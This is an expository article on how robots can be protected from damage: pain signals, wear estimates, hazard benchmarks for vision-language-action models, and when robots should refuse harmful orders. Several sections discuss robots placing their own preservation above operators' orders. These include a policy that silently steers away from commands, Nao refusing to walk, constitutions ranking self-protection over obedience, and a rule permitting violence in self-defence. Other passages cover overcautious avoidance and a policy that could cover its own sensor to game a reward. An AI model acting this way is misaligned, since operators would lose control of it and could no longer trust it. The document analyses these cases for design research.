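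Other findings from the drives apply less well to the fleet. How heavily a drive was used had little to do with whether it failed, so the data don't show that different work would have prevented the next fault. Pinheiro and colleagues also found that more than 56% of the failed drives had shown none of the four strongest warning signs, whereas every incident in the fleet produces a pain signal.

Every machine in the main simulation also has a defect. When only 9% of the machines had one, the full system still lost 61% of the defective machines, compared with 76% without the signal. With the default amount of exploration, the signal made practically no difference. A policy that rarely encounters damaged machines in training has little chance to learn how to use the signal.

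### Limits of the theory

Maass lists ten limits of his theory, the most serious being that a work rule can reverse the floor layer's result. If a rule caps kneeling for everyone, the working life of the worker with the signal and retention is on average one year shorter than that of the worker without them, and 44% of workers lose time. The equivalent for a robot would be a manufacturer's limit on how long a joint may carry a heavy load. Where such a limit already protects the joint, extra caution may only reduce output.

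The evidence for retention is also less clear than the fleet's main result suggests. Maass repeated the training with a search method that tries many policies and keeps the best. The fleet again lost most of its machines without the signal, but it lost none without the memory. The policy received its own previous action as an input, so it could use its next action to mark a job as harmful and read that mark a month later. Even without this input or the memory, the search found a policy that lost no machines, probably because the pain signal reflects the previous action. Retention may still be necessary, but it doesn't require a separate memory.

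In a version of the knee model with sudden injuries, removing the memory and all summaries of earlier signals slightly lengthened working life, contrary to the prediction. Maass suspects the smaller input was easier to learn from.

He also describes bugs that had produced convincing but false negative results. He warns that fixing them never made the effect smaller, a pattern one might expect from a researcher who hopes for a particular answer, although one correction on his list reduced the floor layer's gain from 5.1 to 4.4 years. As a safeguard, he set the knee model's severity by comparing its early retirements with the records of 325,549 Swedish construction workers, but the machine worlds have no comparable check.

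### Wear estimates on real hardware

Engineers can also reduce wear without a pain signal, by calculating it from a model. Wu, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Prolonging Tool Life*, trained a robot arm to use plastic tools in a way that makes them last. Their program simulates the stress in each part of the tool and adds up the damage with Miner's rule:

D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of load cycles at one stress level, and N₁ is the number that would break the material at that level. For example, 1,000 cycles at a stress that breaks the part after 10,000, plus 500 at a stress that breaks it after 2,000, give D = 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.35. The part could then survive about 1.9 more runs of the same kind (1/0.35 − 1). The weakest part determines the tool's remaining life, which the program adds to the reward after each successful attempt.

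The team repeated each task on a real robot arm until the tool broke or the test reached a preset limit. The table gives the average number of runs over three trials. The tools had small notches to make them break sooner.

| Task and tool | Trained for the task only | Trained for tool life too |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing an object, tool 1 | 844 | 1,682 |
| Pushing an object, tool 2 | 281 | over 900 |
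| Opening a door, tool 1 | 611 | over 1,900 |
| Opening a door, tool 2 | 522 | 824 |

In simulation, a policy trained to minimise torque at the robot's hand did worse on all the tools, because a contact that needs little torque can still concentrate stress in a thin part of the tool. Using torque as the pain signal for a robot's own limbs could lead to the same problem.

A robot arm's joints also need separate estimates. *RUL-Aware RRT** (2026), a method for planning an arm's movements, balances estimated remaining life across six joints. If five joints have 100 days left and one has 40, the total is 540 days, but the arm will need a repair after 40. Six joints with 80 days each total 480 days but keep the arm working twice as long.

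The calculated damage is only as accurate as the model used to calculate it. Wu and colleagues can estimate stress only in simulation, so their robot can't detect when a tool has become weaker than the model predicts. It therefore uses a nearly broken tool the same way as a new one.

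## Protection against hazards the designers did not specify

Outside the laboratory, a robot meets hazards that its designers did not account for in its sensors, training or reward. Whether it is protected depends on what has changed from the conditions they designed for.

| Situation | Example | What the robot needs |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar hazard in a new place | a hot oven in an unfamiliar kitchen | a policy that recognises the hazard in new surroundings |
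| A new hazard that an existing sensor detects | a blocked air vent that overheats a motor | a pain signal that still influences its actions after training |
| A hazard that no sensor detects | water seeping into a joint | knowledge from another source, such as text |
| Harm to others | a grip that bruises a person's arm | a signal that represents harm to someone else's body |

### A familiar hazard in a new place

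Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether an agent that has learned about a danger also avoids it in surroundings it has never seen. Their agent moved through simulated 5 × 5 grids, each with walls, one goal and one square of lava. It earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava. In the harder version, it saw only the 3 × 3 area around it and uncovered the map as it moved. The team trained deep Q-networks on up to 1,000 grids, then tested them on new ones without further learning.

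Even after near-perfect performance on 1,000 training grids, the network entered the lava on some new grids. Across all methods and amounts of training, the plotted rates of entering the lava in the harder version reach about 9%. The test was easier than a real kitchen would be, because the lava always looked the same and the new grids differed from the training grids only in where things were.

Kenton and colleagues tried two remedies. One averaged the estimates of nine separately trained networks, so that one network's wrong estimate had less influence. The other added a "blocker", a danger model that blocked any move whose estimated chance of ending in the lava was above 50%. Both made catastrophes less frequent but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with the blocker reached the goal less often than the plain network, possibly because the blocker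 also stopped harmless moves.

Averaging did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to jump over lava. In a summary of the work, the Oxford research group OATML (2019) notes that a jump can take about five steps, during which the agent can't change course, and suspects that averaging five agents mixes parts of different plans. Disagreement among the agents did help to predict a catastrophe one step ahead, at least after training on only a few levels, but that is too late for an agent about to land in lava.

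The 2019 test used grids generated by the same random process as the training grids. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a stricter design, in which obstacles and goals cluster near the centre during training and near the edges during testing. An agent that has learned to be careful only near the centre could pass the 2019 test and fail this one.

A policy may also have to work in a body it wasn't trained in. The most detailed recent measurements of this problem come from medicine. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight algorithms with damage constraints to recommend insulin doses and meals. They trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others. The danger, blood sugar outside a safe range, was the same for every patient, but each body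 responded differently to insulin in ways the policy couldn't observe. A robot policy faces a similar problem when engineers install it in a machine whose joints wear faster.

Seven of the eight algorithms kept the training patient's blood sugar in the safe range for 83 to 89% of the time. For new patients, this fell to between 74 and 78%, below the 80% the researchers required. The eighth algorithm did badly on all the patients. A policy that stays within a safety limit in training may therefore exceed it in a body with different properties.

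Kwon and colleagues recovered much of the loss with a shield, a program that predicts the result of each proposed action and makes dangerous ones less likely. It adapts its predictions to each patient's recent measurements. The headline gain of 13 to 14 percentage points is for two of the better algorithms in patients with type 2 diabetes who use an insulin pump. The same algorithms gained 4 to 8 points in the other two patient groups. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made results worse, because its large insulin corrections pushed blood sugar too low and it then had to recommend food.

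The change of body usually occurs when a robot's controller moves from simulation to hardware. The standard precaution is to train on many simulated versions of the robot and limit the average damage, but one version can take heavy damage while the average stays within the limit. If nine versions take 1 unit of damage each and the tenth takes 10, the average is 1.9, which meets a limit of 2. A real robot that resembles the tenth version will take about 10 units, five times the limit.

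As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, add a cost for situations in which the simulated versions disagree about what happens next:

c′ = c + λv

Here c is the ordinary damage cost, v is the variance of the predictions, summed over the quantities that describe the robot's state, and λ is the weight given to this disagreement. If three versions predict that a foot will move at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second, the variance is 0.01. If they predict 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 1, and the policy learns to avoid that step. On a four-legged robot, the disagreement peaked when the robot stumbled or flipped over. The method kept two kinds of real robot within their safety limits without any training on the hardware. Ordinary averaging often fails to do this.

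This is the best evidence that learned protection can still work when a robot's surroundings or body change. The mathematical guarantee holds only if the real robot and its surroundings are close enough to the simulated versions, and the designers still have to define the damage cost c.

### A new hazard that an existing sensor detects

A sensor responds to a physical quantity whatever its cause. A thermometer in a motor registers heat from a blocked vent or a hot day as well as from a heavy load, even if the designers considered only heavy loads. Reflexes and firmware cut-offs therefore protect against any cause that pushes the reading over the threshold.

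Learned avoidance works against new causes of damage only if the policy still receives the damage signal after training. A damage penalty affects the robot only while it learns. For example, the heat-saving policy of Ségas and colleagues would not react to a blocked vent because it has no temperature input. Wan and colleagues' policy would react because it receives temperature as an input.

A robot's response to an unforeseen hazard can still be wrong, because the robot learned it for a different cause. For example, a walking robot trained to stay cool learns to use less torque. Next to a furnace where the air is 85 °C, using less torque can't keep a motor below 80 °C, because even an idle motor eventually reaches the temperature of the air. The robot has to walk away, but nothing in its training connected heat with its location.

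Foreseeing a new hazard is harder than detecting it. Sur's experiment with a rotating bar is one of the few to change the hazard while keeping the same detector. When the bar turned the other way, a collision still disturbed the arm, but the learned warnings were almost useless. A robot in this position has to be damaged at least once, and then must remember what it learned to avoid being damaged again.

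### Hazards that no sensor detects

Water can ruin a robot's electronics without pressing on its skin or heating its motors. If no sensor registers the water, no reflex starts, the damage penalty stays at zero and the danger model has no examples to learn from. The method of As and colleagues doesn't help either if none of its simulated versions includes water. They all predict the same dry outcome, and the extra penalty is zero because it depends on differences between their predictions.

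A robot that cannot sense a corrosive splash may detect its consequences later, when a corroded bearing needs more current or a joint moves differently from what the robot's self-model predicts. By then the damage is done, and the splash may have happened weeks earlier, too long ago for a discounted penalty to teach the robot to avoid it.

Robots built on language and vision models can also draw on general knowledge about hazards. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands, usually starts as a model trained on text and images from the internet, many of which show or mention that water ruins electronics. Its developers then train it further on recordings of robots at work. A robot controlled by such a model might keep its wrist out of the sink even if it was never penalised for getting wet. Where this knowledge predicts the damage, Maass's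 conditions imply that a pain signal adds little.

But a robot can't work out from general knowledge whether its own wrist is sealed, and some robots can wash dishes all day while others fail after a splash. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) includes a test in which a model receives the limits of a particular robot body and has to point to the objects in a picture that meet them. In one example, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all gave unsafe answers. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, summarises the finding as an "embodiment gap", meaning that no model reasoned adequately about the limits of a specific body. Developers have since replaced those 2025 models with stronger ones, and Google DeepMind used a successor test in its evaluation of Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

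A test of unspecified hazards has to leave the danger out of the instructions, so it can't tell the model, for example, that the robot's wrist isn't waterproof. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) use 12,279 planning tasks in which the model has to infer the danger from a description of the scene. They then check the plan itself, which matters because a model can recognise a danger when asked about it and still choose a dangerous sequence of actions.

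The knowledge also has to affect the motor commands. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *RedVLA* with six vision-language-action models in simulation. They left the instruction unchanged and added one hazardous object to the scene, close to where the arm would move or grasp. If the robot did nothing unsafe, they moved the object towards the arm's path and tried again, up to ten times. They counted damage to the robot as one of four kinds of harm, along with damage to objects, misuse of dangerous items and harm to the surroundings.

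Across all four kinds, the models behaved unsafely in 65 to 95% of trials. These figures describe a worst case, because the team searched for positions that cause unsafe behaviour. Before any shifting, the rate was 39 to 57%, though the team had already chosen the objects and their positions to provoke such behaviour. On real arms, the researchers placed a knife on the target object or cups in the way, and the robots grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials. The models had presumably learned much about knives from text and images, but this did not stop the arm from grasping one. Nobody had told the robots to look out for hazards, so an explicit warning might have helped.

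More capable models behaved unsafely more often. One model completed 76.5% of ordinary tasks and behaved unsafely in 64.9% of the hazardous trials, while an improved version completed 97.1% and behaved unsafely in 90.5%. Part of the reason may be that a clumsy robot often fails before it reaches the hazard.

The team also trained a guard that monitors the model's internal activity and halts the arm when it predicts unsafe behaviour. The guard cut the unsafe rate from 90.9% to 31.4% on the kinds of task used in its training, and from 98.3% to 46.7% on two new tasks. It also interfered more with harmless work on the new tasks, lowering the success rate by 10 percentage points instead of 4. Like the blocker in Kenton and colleagues' grids, the guard protects less well against hazards in settings that were not part of its training.

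Other benchmarks have the same limit, because somebody has to decide what counts as harm. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) lists 13 categories of hazard. The physical ones include excessive force and unsafe closeness to heat, while the rest concern faulty instructions and disturbed vision. The list doesn't mention liquids. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks limits throughout a task. In one successful run, the contact force exceeded its limit for a single control step, which a check of the final result would have missed. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) counts injury to a robot, person or animal as a harmful outcome, but in scenarios where the instruction itself leads to the harm.

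*OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), a simulator from the University of Texas, counts damage to the robot itself as well as to its surroundings. According to the project page (RobIn Lab, 2026), it converts contact forces, heat and liquid into mechanical, thermal and fluid damage, and researchers can use it to test vision-language-action models. They could therefore test directly whether knowledge from text helps a robot avoid water damage. They could give the robot a task beside a sink, leave water out of its instructions and its reward, and count how often it damages itself. If they instead train the robot with fluid damage as a penalty, water becomes a specified hazard, but the penalty still omits slow corrosion.

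### What the robot has learned to avoid

When a robot avoids a hazard, its behaviour doesn't show exactly what it is avoiding. Suppose a robot is trained near a hotplate with a red warning lamp. Whenever its wrist passes over the plate, the lamp is on, and the heat damages the wrist and raises its temperature sensor's reading. One policy might avoid the damage, another the high reading and a third the lamp. As long as the three occur together, all these policies produce the same movements and earn the same reward, so training can't distinguish them.

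The training setup can affect what a robot learns to avoid. If the camera detects a lamp before the lamp warms the robot's wrist, the lamp is the easiest signal to learn from. The Nao robot learned to treat a black object as a warning cue in this way. If the designers calculate the penalty from a sensor reading, a policy that keeps the reading low avoids the penalty even if the wrist is damaged. Damage that the sensor misses influences the policy only if it also reduces the task reward. A robot could also learn to avoid something that isn't part of the hazard, such as being switched off, if operators always switch it off after damage.

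An experiment can separate the three by presenting them one at a time. The robot has to carry cups across a table, either directly over the hotplate or by a detour that takes a few seconds longer.

| Conditions on the direct route | Sensor reading | Wrist | The robot takes the detour if it avoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, plate cold | normal | safe | the lamp |
| Lamp off, plate cold, a tiny heater warms only the sensor | high | safe | the reading |
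| Lamp off, plate hot, an insulating cap covers the sensor | normal | damaged | the damage |

The robot needs to be able to predict what will happen in each case, or it might cross the hot plate out of ignorance. It should have encountered the heater and the cap in earlier harmless trials, and it needs a way to detect that the plate is hot, such as a thermal camera. The experimenters should also place a harmless new object on the direct route to check that the robot doesn't detour around anything unfamiliar. A cheap replaceable wrist would keep the cost down.

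A thermal image is a cue, so a detour in the last case might mean only that the robot avoids bright patches in the image. No experiment can remove this doubt completely, because a robot can learn about damage only through some signal. But the experimenters can vary the signal, using steam in one trial and a written warning in another. If the robot takes the detour every time, avoidance of a single cue can't explain it.

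A harder version of the test leaves the sensor's cap within the robot's reach. A policy that avoids only high sensor readings could put the cap on the sensor and carry the cups straight over the hot plate.

Designers can use the same idea in training by sometimes turning the lamp on above a cold plate, so that a policy that avoids the lamp wastes time and loses reward. Separating the sensor reading from the damage takes more work, because someone has to inspect the wrist for damage that the sensor missed and enter it into the reward.

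### Avoiding too much

A robot that avoids the lamp also avoids cold plates. Some excess of this kind is useful, since no two hot pans look exactly alike and a robot that avoided only the pan that burned it would soon burn itself on another. A simple similarity curve shows the trade-off. Let x measure how much a new object differs from one that caused 10 points of damage, and let the damage the robot expects from the new object be

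10 · e^(−x/w)

where w sets how far the avoidance spreads. Handling an object earns 2 points, so the robot leaves it alone if it expects more than 2 points of damage. That is the case when x is less than w × ln 5, or about 1.6w.

In this example, only objects with x below 1 are actually harmful, and the robot meets objects whose x values are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The table shows the share of all objects in each group.

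| Width w | Objects avoided | Harmless but avoided | Harmful but handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6% | 0% | 4% |
| 1 | 16% | 6% | 0% |
| 3 | 48% | 38% | 0% |

Experience corrects a curve that is too narrow, because the robot takes damage from the objects it wrongly handles and learns to avoid them, but it doesn't correct a curve that is too wide. With w = 3, the robot expects 3.7 points of damage from an object at x = 3. If it handled the object once without harm and moved its estimate halfway to zero, it would expect only 1.8 points and would handle such objects from then on. Because it never handles one, the estimate stays at 3.7, and its records would contain no damage from such objects even if all of them were dangerous.

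During training, random actions occasionally break this cycle. After training, the agent usually stops exploring, so any excess avoidance it has learned is permanent. The safety record in Maass's model doesn't help, because it grows only when the agent does the activity.

A deliberate trial can be worth the risk if the robot will meet the object often. Let q be the probability that the object is harmful, L the damage if it is, b the reward for each use and N the number of occasions on which the robot could use it. If one trial settles the question, it pays when

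(1 − q)Nb > qL

With q = 0.3, L = 10 and b = 2, a trial for a single use has an expected gain of 1.4 points and an expected loss of 3. With three uses, the expected gain rises to 4.2 points, which exceeds the loss. A robot that considers only the next use will therefore keep avoiding an object that it should test. A slow, light touch reduces L, and testing with a spare robot or in a simulator avoids putting the main robot at risk. If the damage could destroy the robot, L is so large that avoiding the object without evidence may be the right choice.

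Methods that penalise uncertainty make excess avoidance more likely. As and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may avoid rewarding situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. Better simulation can reduce this problem, but the robot's experience after training can't, because it avoids the situations that could show it was wrong.

### Harm to others

Asada (2019), in *Artificial Pain May Induce Empathy, Morality, and Ethics in the Conscious Mind of Robots*, proposes that a robot's own pain signal could also be the basis for protecting others. In this hypothesis, engineers build a pain system into a robot, and the robot develops a counterpart to mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. This counterpart lets the robot feel others' pain. Empathy develops from that, followed by a simple form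 of morality, and eventually the robot both behaves morally and deserves moral consideration.

The paper's new experimental evidence concerns only the beginning of this sequence. Asada's group built a soft touch sensor whose signal rises more sharply for a hammer blow than for a rubbing finger. Such a sensor could serve as an artificial nociceptor. Asada calls the part about moral behaviour "a story of fantasy" for now. Yue (2022), in *The Making of Imago Hominis*, objects that Asada has no empirical evidence that a robot with such a system would feel pain or become aware of others' suffering. The objection is correct, although Asada presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

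Feng, Zeng and Lu (2022), in *Brain-Inspired Affective Empathy Computational Model and Its Application on Altruistic Rescue Task*, simulated how an agent with its own pain signal could come to respond to another's. They took the idea from experiments in which rats learned to free trapped companions. Their first agent explores a grid that contains a dangerous object. After the agent hits this object, its movements go wrong, so that a command to go right takes it left. As on Feng and Zeng's Nao, the mismatch between predicted and actual movement switches on a pain signal, which here turns the agent red.

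The agent can see its own colour, so each time it turns red, the neurons that produce the colour and those that detect it are active together. The connection between them grows stronger over 100 rounds of training. Afterwards, seeing red activates some of the neurons for turning red, and these activate the pain neurons, even when it is another agent that is red. A separate group of neurons keeps the observer from turning red itself.

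In the rescue task, the trained agent is in a safe area and a second agent is in the danger zone. The second agent hits the dangerous object and turns red, which activates the trained agent's pain signal. By chance, the trained agent touches a switch that opens a passage. The second agent immediately moves to safety, recovers and turns green, and the trained agent's pain signal stops. The program treats this relief as a reward, and with repetition the trained agent learns the shortest route to the switch.

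In this experiment, the agent learned only the connection between seeing red and its own pain signal, and the route to the switch. The researchers gave both agents the same colour display, fixed the connections between the pain neurons and the neurons for turning red, and made the injured agent leave and recover automatically as soon as the passage opened. Feng and colleagues describe the reward as intrinsic, in contrast to one that humans set in advance, but they decided that relief from the pain signal should count as a reward. The first agent also lost nothing by rescuing the other, and it had no other way to stop its own pain signal.

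The experiment therefore can't show whether the agent learned to help, because the other agent's injury, the observer's pain signal and the colour red begin and end together, as the damage, the reading and the lamp do at the hotplate. A second switch that turned the injured agent green without freeing it would help separate them. The observer's pain signal depends only on the colour it sees, so this switch would also stop the signal, and the agent would probably use whichever switch was closer.

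To respond to human pain, a robot has to detect it in a person's face, voice or movements. The robot's own pain signal is also a poor measure of what harms a person. A motor at 70 °C is well within the limits of the robots described earlier, but its casing can burn skin. A robot that has never had a pain signal at 70 °C can't infer from its own experience that this temperature harms people. To prevent burns, designers have to give the robot a separate limit based on human skin, so burns are also a hazard they have to specify.

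## Orders that would damage the robot

A person may order a robot to do something that would damage it, such as reaching into a hot oven or climbing stairs with an overheated knee motor. The robot's response depends on whether the software protecting it is a reflex, a trained policy, or a planner, which turns instructions into a series of tasks.

### Where the conflict arises

A reflex can interrupt a commanded motion. Wang and colleagues' humanoid pulls a limb away from an obstacle even if a remote operator is commanding the limb to keep going. The designers decided this when they set the reflex's threshold, and the reflex is over before the operator can react. To override it, someone has to raise the threshold or switch the reflex off before repeating the order. A person also has to restart the arm that goes limp after severe pain.

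A trained policy can deviate from an order without signalling a refusal. When Wan and colleagues commanded their simulated four-legged robot to climb stairs while its motors were hot, it often turned away from the commanded heading to limit heating. The designers had set this trade-off during training, through the weights they gave to following commands and to staying cool, and no part of the program compared the order with the damage at that moment. The operator sees only a robot that steers badly, and repeating the command doesn't help. In this design, a second policy makes the protective corrections, so an operator could switch it off and keep the ordinary policy. If a single policy has learned both to follow commands and to protect the robot, the operator needs direct control of the motors or a different policy.

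A planner receives an order before the robot moves, and can reject it and give a reason. The person can then supply new information, show that they have the authority to insist, or change the planner's rules. Even if the planner then accepts an order to reach into a hot oven, a heat reflex may still pull the arm out.

### Fixed priority and weighing

A planner can rank its rules so that a higher one always prevails, or it can weight each consideration and compare the totals. Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, first stated in full in his short story "Runaround" (1942), are a ranking. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. A robot that followed this ranking strictly would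 obey an order to walk off a cliff.

In the story, however, the laws work more like weights. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, urgently need selenium for their life support. Donovan tells a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool, without mentioning the urgency. There is danger near the pool, and Speedy's makers had strengthened its Third Law because it was expensive. The weak order and the strong self-protection balance at a certain distance from the pool, so Speedy keeps circling the pool at that distance.

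A simple formula reproduces this behaviour. Let the order pull the robot towards the pool with a constant strength A, and let the danger push it away with a strength of B/d, where d is the distance to the pool. The two balance at

d = B/A

With A = 2 and B = 100, the robot stops approaching at 50 metres. An order worded five times as strongly brings it to 10 metres, but no order brings it all the way, because the push grows without limit as d shrinks. When the engineers increase the danger by putting acid in Speedy's path, the robot just moves to a new route where the two drives balance again. Powell finally walks out into the deadly heat, and the First Law, which outranks both drives, makes Speedy rescue him.

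Speedy gets stuck circling because at every moment it balances the order to fetch selenium against the danger of going closer. A planner that compares whole plans would either fetch the selenium or return to base, since circling takes time and brings back no selenium.

Comparing plans requires numbers, and these can be wrong. Suppose an order is worth 5 points and the robot estimates a 30% chance of damage costing 20. Obeying is then worth

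5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1

and refusing is worth 0, so the robot refuses. If the true chance is only 10%, obeying is worth 5 − 0.1 × 20 = 3, and the refusal is a mistake that costs the owner 3 points. The break-even chance is 5/20, or 25%.

If a danger model overestimates the odds of damage by a factor of about four, it will estimate a 10% chance as 30%. Training the model on equal numbers of safe and dangerous examples can produce a much larger error, and a robot that refuses an order gets no experience to correct the error.

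The table compares three ways of deciding, with damage again costing 20 points.

| Order | Chance of damage | Value of obeying | Obedience first | Self-protection first | Weighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, worth 5 | 10% | 3 | obeys | refuses | obeys |
| Routine, worth 5 | 30% | −1 | obeys | refuses | refuses |
| Urgent, worth 50 | 30% | 44 | obeys | refuses | obeys |
| Trivial, worth 1 | 100% | −19 | obeys | refuses | refuses |

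Weighing gives the best result in every row, but only if the robot has an accurate value for the order. If it values every order at 5 points, it refuses the urgent one and misses out on 44 points. Donovan's casual wording caused the same kind of error.

Strict self-protection would also keep the robot from acting at all, as a damage limit of zero does. Designers have to allow some risk, such as a 5% chance of damage, and they are already weighing damage against usefulness when they choose that threshold.

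Fixed priority is better suited to preventing harm to people. If injuring someone counted as −1,000 points, 201 orders worth 5 points each would outweigh one injury. A fixed priority rules out this trade. Damage to a robot is different because the loss falls mostly on the owner, who may reasonably accept it. It therefore makes sense to rank human safety above everything else and to weigh orders against damage to the robot, as long as that damage doesn't endanger anyone.

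### A robot at the edge of a table

*Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) describes a program that lets a Nao robot reject orders and explain why. The robot accepts an order only if five conditions are met. It must know how to carry out the order, be physically able to, and be free to do it now. The person's role must oblige the robot to obey, and the task must not violate a rule.

A person in the supervisor role can order ordinary tasks, while some tasks are reserved for an administrator. In a separate demonstration, the robot rejected an order because the person did not have the right role. The program combines role and rules as follows:

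obliged to do X, and not permitted to leave X undone ⇒ adopt X as a goal

A task counts as unsafe if it could harm any agent, including the robot, and the robot is permitted to skip unsafe tasks. Under the formula, the robot adopts a goal only if it isn't permitted to skip it, so it always refuses unsafe tasks.

In the main demonstration, the Nao sat down and stood up on command. It then stood facing the edge of a table, and the person told it to walk forward. The walking program checked the robot's sonar, which detected no surface ahead, so the robot refused. When the person repeated the order, the program had already recorded the missing surface and rejected the order at the permission stage. The robot replied, "But, it is unsafe." The person promised to catch it, the robot said "Okay", and at the next order it walked forward.

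The promise worked because the safety rule allows for exceptions and the promise changed the robot's assessment of the danger. Telling the robot that the walk was urgent would have made no difference, because the rules assign no value to tasks. The rules also contain no probabilities, and any possible harm counts. The robot doesn't check whether the person is strong enough, close enough or honest enough to catch it, so anyone whose orders it accepts could get it to walk off the table with a false promise.

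IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* points out that this robot reverses the order of Asimov's Second and Third Laws, since it ignores orders that would harm it. This is true of the two refusals, but the robot's ranking is weaker than Asimov's because a few words can suspend it. Briggs and Scheutz presented the demonstrations as proofs of concept and planned more systematic tests, including some in which people would command the robot in their own words.

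### The case for disobedience and a reply

The main argument for letting robots disobey is that people give bad orders. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021) consider it critical that robots can reject commands that violate norms and could harm people. In Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, Briggs says accepting an order should depend on more than whether the robot can carry it out. The interviewer compares such robots to soldiers, who are trained to follow orders but must use judgment about illegal ones.

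The comparison with soldiers supports a robot that refuses to harm others, but it is a poor argument for self-protection, since armies expect soldiers to obey lawful orders that put them in danger. A better reason for a robot to refuse an order that damages only itself is that the person would regret giving it, perhaps because they had not noticed that the oven was on.

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, give this reasoning a mathematical form. In their model, the robot has no interests of its own. It shares the person's reward, but only the person knows what that reward is, and the robot has to infer it from the orders it receives. Damage to the robot therefore counts only as much as the person minds it. People usually give good orders but sometimes make mistakes, according to

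probability of ordering action a ∝ e^(Q(a)/β)

where Q(a) is the action's value to the person and β measures how erratic the person is. With β near 0 they almost always order the best action, and with a very large β they choose at random.

Milli and colleagues prove that if a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that makes the best possible inference from orders about what the person wants gets better results for them than one that always obeys. To do so, it must sometimes disobey. In the long run, the robot gains more from disobedience when the person is erratic, but it takes longer to learn what such a person wants.

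The model also shows why an order should make a robot more willing to accept damage. Suppose a task is worth 5 points and carries a 30% chance of damage. The robot thinks it 80% likely that its owner would lose 20 points if it were damaged, which gives the task a net value of −1. It thinks it 20% likely that the owner is about to replace it anyway and would lose only 5, which gives the task a net value of 3.5. The average net value is −0.1, so the robot wouldn't do the task without an order.

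The owner then orders the robot to do the task. If the only alternative is doing nothing and β = 2, an owner who minds the damage gives this order 38% of the time, and one who doesn't gives it 85% of the time. The order raises the probability that the owner doesn't mind from 20% to about 36%. This raises the task's average value to about 0.6, so the robot should obey. A robot that doesn't treat orders as evidence of whether the owner minds the damage will refuse too often.

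The inference can go badly wrong if the robot's model of the person is incomplete. The model assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of an action's features. Suppose a cleaning robot's model has only two features, progress and wear, both proportional to its speed. Full speed is best if progress matters more, and standing still is best if wear matters more, so no weights make half speed the single best choice. If the owner orders half speed because full speed would wake a baby, the robot treats this sensible order as a mistake because its model doesn't include noise.

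Milli and colleagues measured this effect in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person. A robot whose model lacked some of the features disobeyed more than it should and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

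They also propose a way for a robot to discover that its model is incomplete. The robot uses maximum likelihood, picking the preferences that make the orders so far most probable. Such a robot should follow a person's first order as long as some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. In the test, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and calculated for each one whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the first it ever received. If it would have disobeyed too many of them, its model probably lacked something, so it went on obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and made them no worse when none were.

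They reply to the case for disobedience that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make them "err on the side of obedience" until the robots' models are good enough. This is sound advice for orders whose effects the owner can undo, but it applies less well to an order that would wreck the robot. The simulations treat each round as independent of the last, so no action can destroy the robot and end the series. A real robot that obeyed blindly for ten rounds could carry out an order it should have questioned and be destroyed.

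Asking the person is often better than obeying or refusing outright. With the order worth 5 points and a 30% chance of damage, the person might be able to tell whether the danger is real, for example by checking whether the oven is on. If the delay from asking subtracts half a point, a robot that asks first and obeys only in the 70% of cases without danger gains 0.7 × 5 − 0.5 = 3 points on average. Refusing gains nothing, and obeying without asking loses 1 point on average.

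### Rules for robots that run on language models

A robot constitution is a list of written rules that a language model must follow when choosing tasks for a robot. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) describes one that Google DeepMind used when collecting training data with a fleet of robots in four office buildings. A language model proposed tasks based on a description of the scene, and a second pass checked them against the constitution. The fleet made about 77,000 attempts in seven months, with more than 20 robots running at once at the peak.

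The constitution begins with a modified version of Asimov's laws. It first forbids the robot from injuring humans, then requires it to protect itself, and only then requires it to obey human orders. Ahn and colleagues explain that people's requests were a greater danger to their robots than the robots were to people. They also removed the clause about harm through inaction, because the robots could do little to prevent harm.

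More specific rules forbid tasks that involve living things, sharp objects, electrical devices or lifting anything heavier than a book. In the examples, the program rejects putting a new jug in the water cooler because the jug is too heavy. It also rejects lifting a fire extinguisher, which it accepts when the constitution is left out.

These rules are only text in the model's prompt, and Ahn and colleagues note that prompting a model correctly does not guarantee safety. The robots therefore paused whenever the force on their joints exceeded a threshold, regardless of the language model's output. Unless the work area was fenced off, a person kept the robots in sight and could disengage them with a button.

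Later constitutions are less clear about how the robot's own safety ranks. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) uses science fiction to generate rules, which a model then amends. One of the original rules allowed a robot to use violence against humans in immediate self-defence. The amended rule puts human safety above the robot's "own existence", but still allows self-defence against a credible and imminent threat. *AutoRT*'s rules, by contrast, never allow the robot to injure a person to protect itself. *SciFi-Benchmark*'s amended rule also covers conflicting orders from several people, which the robot should resolve by preserving as many lives as possible, but it doesn't cover whether to obey an order that would damage only the robot.

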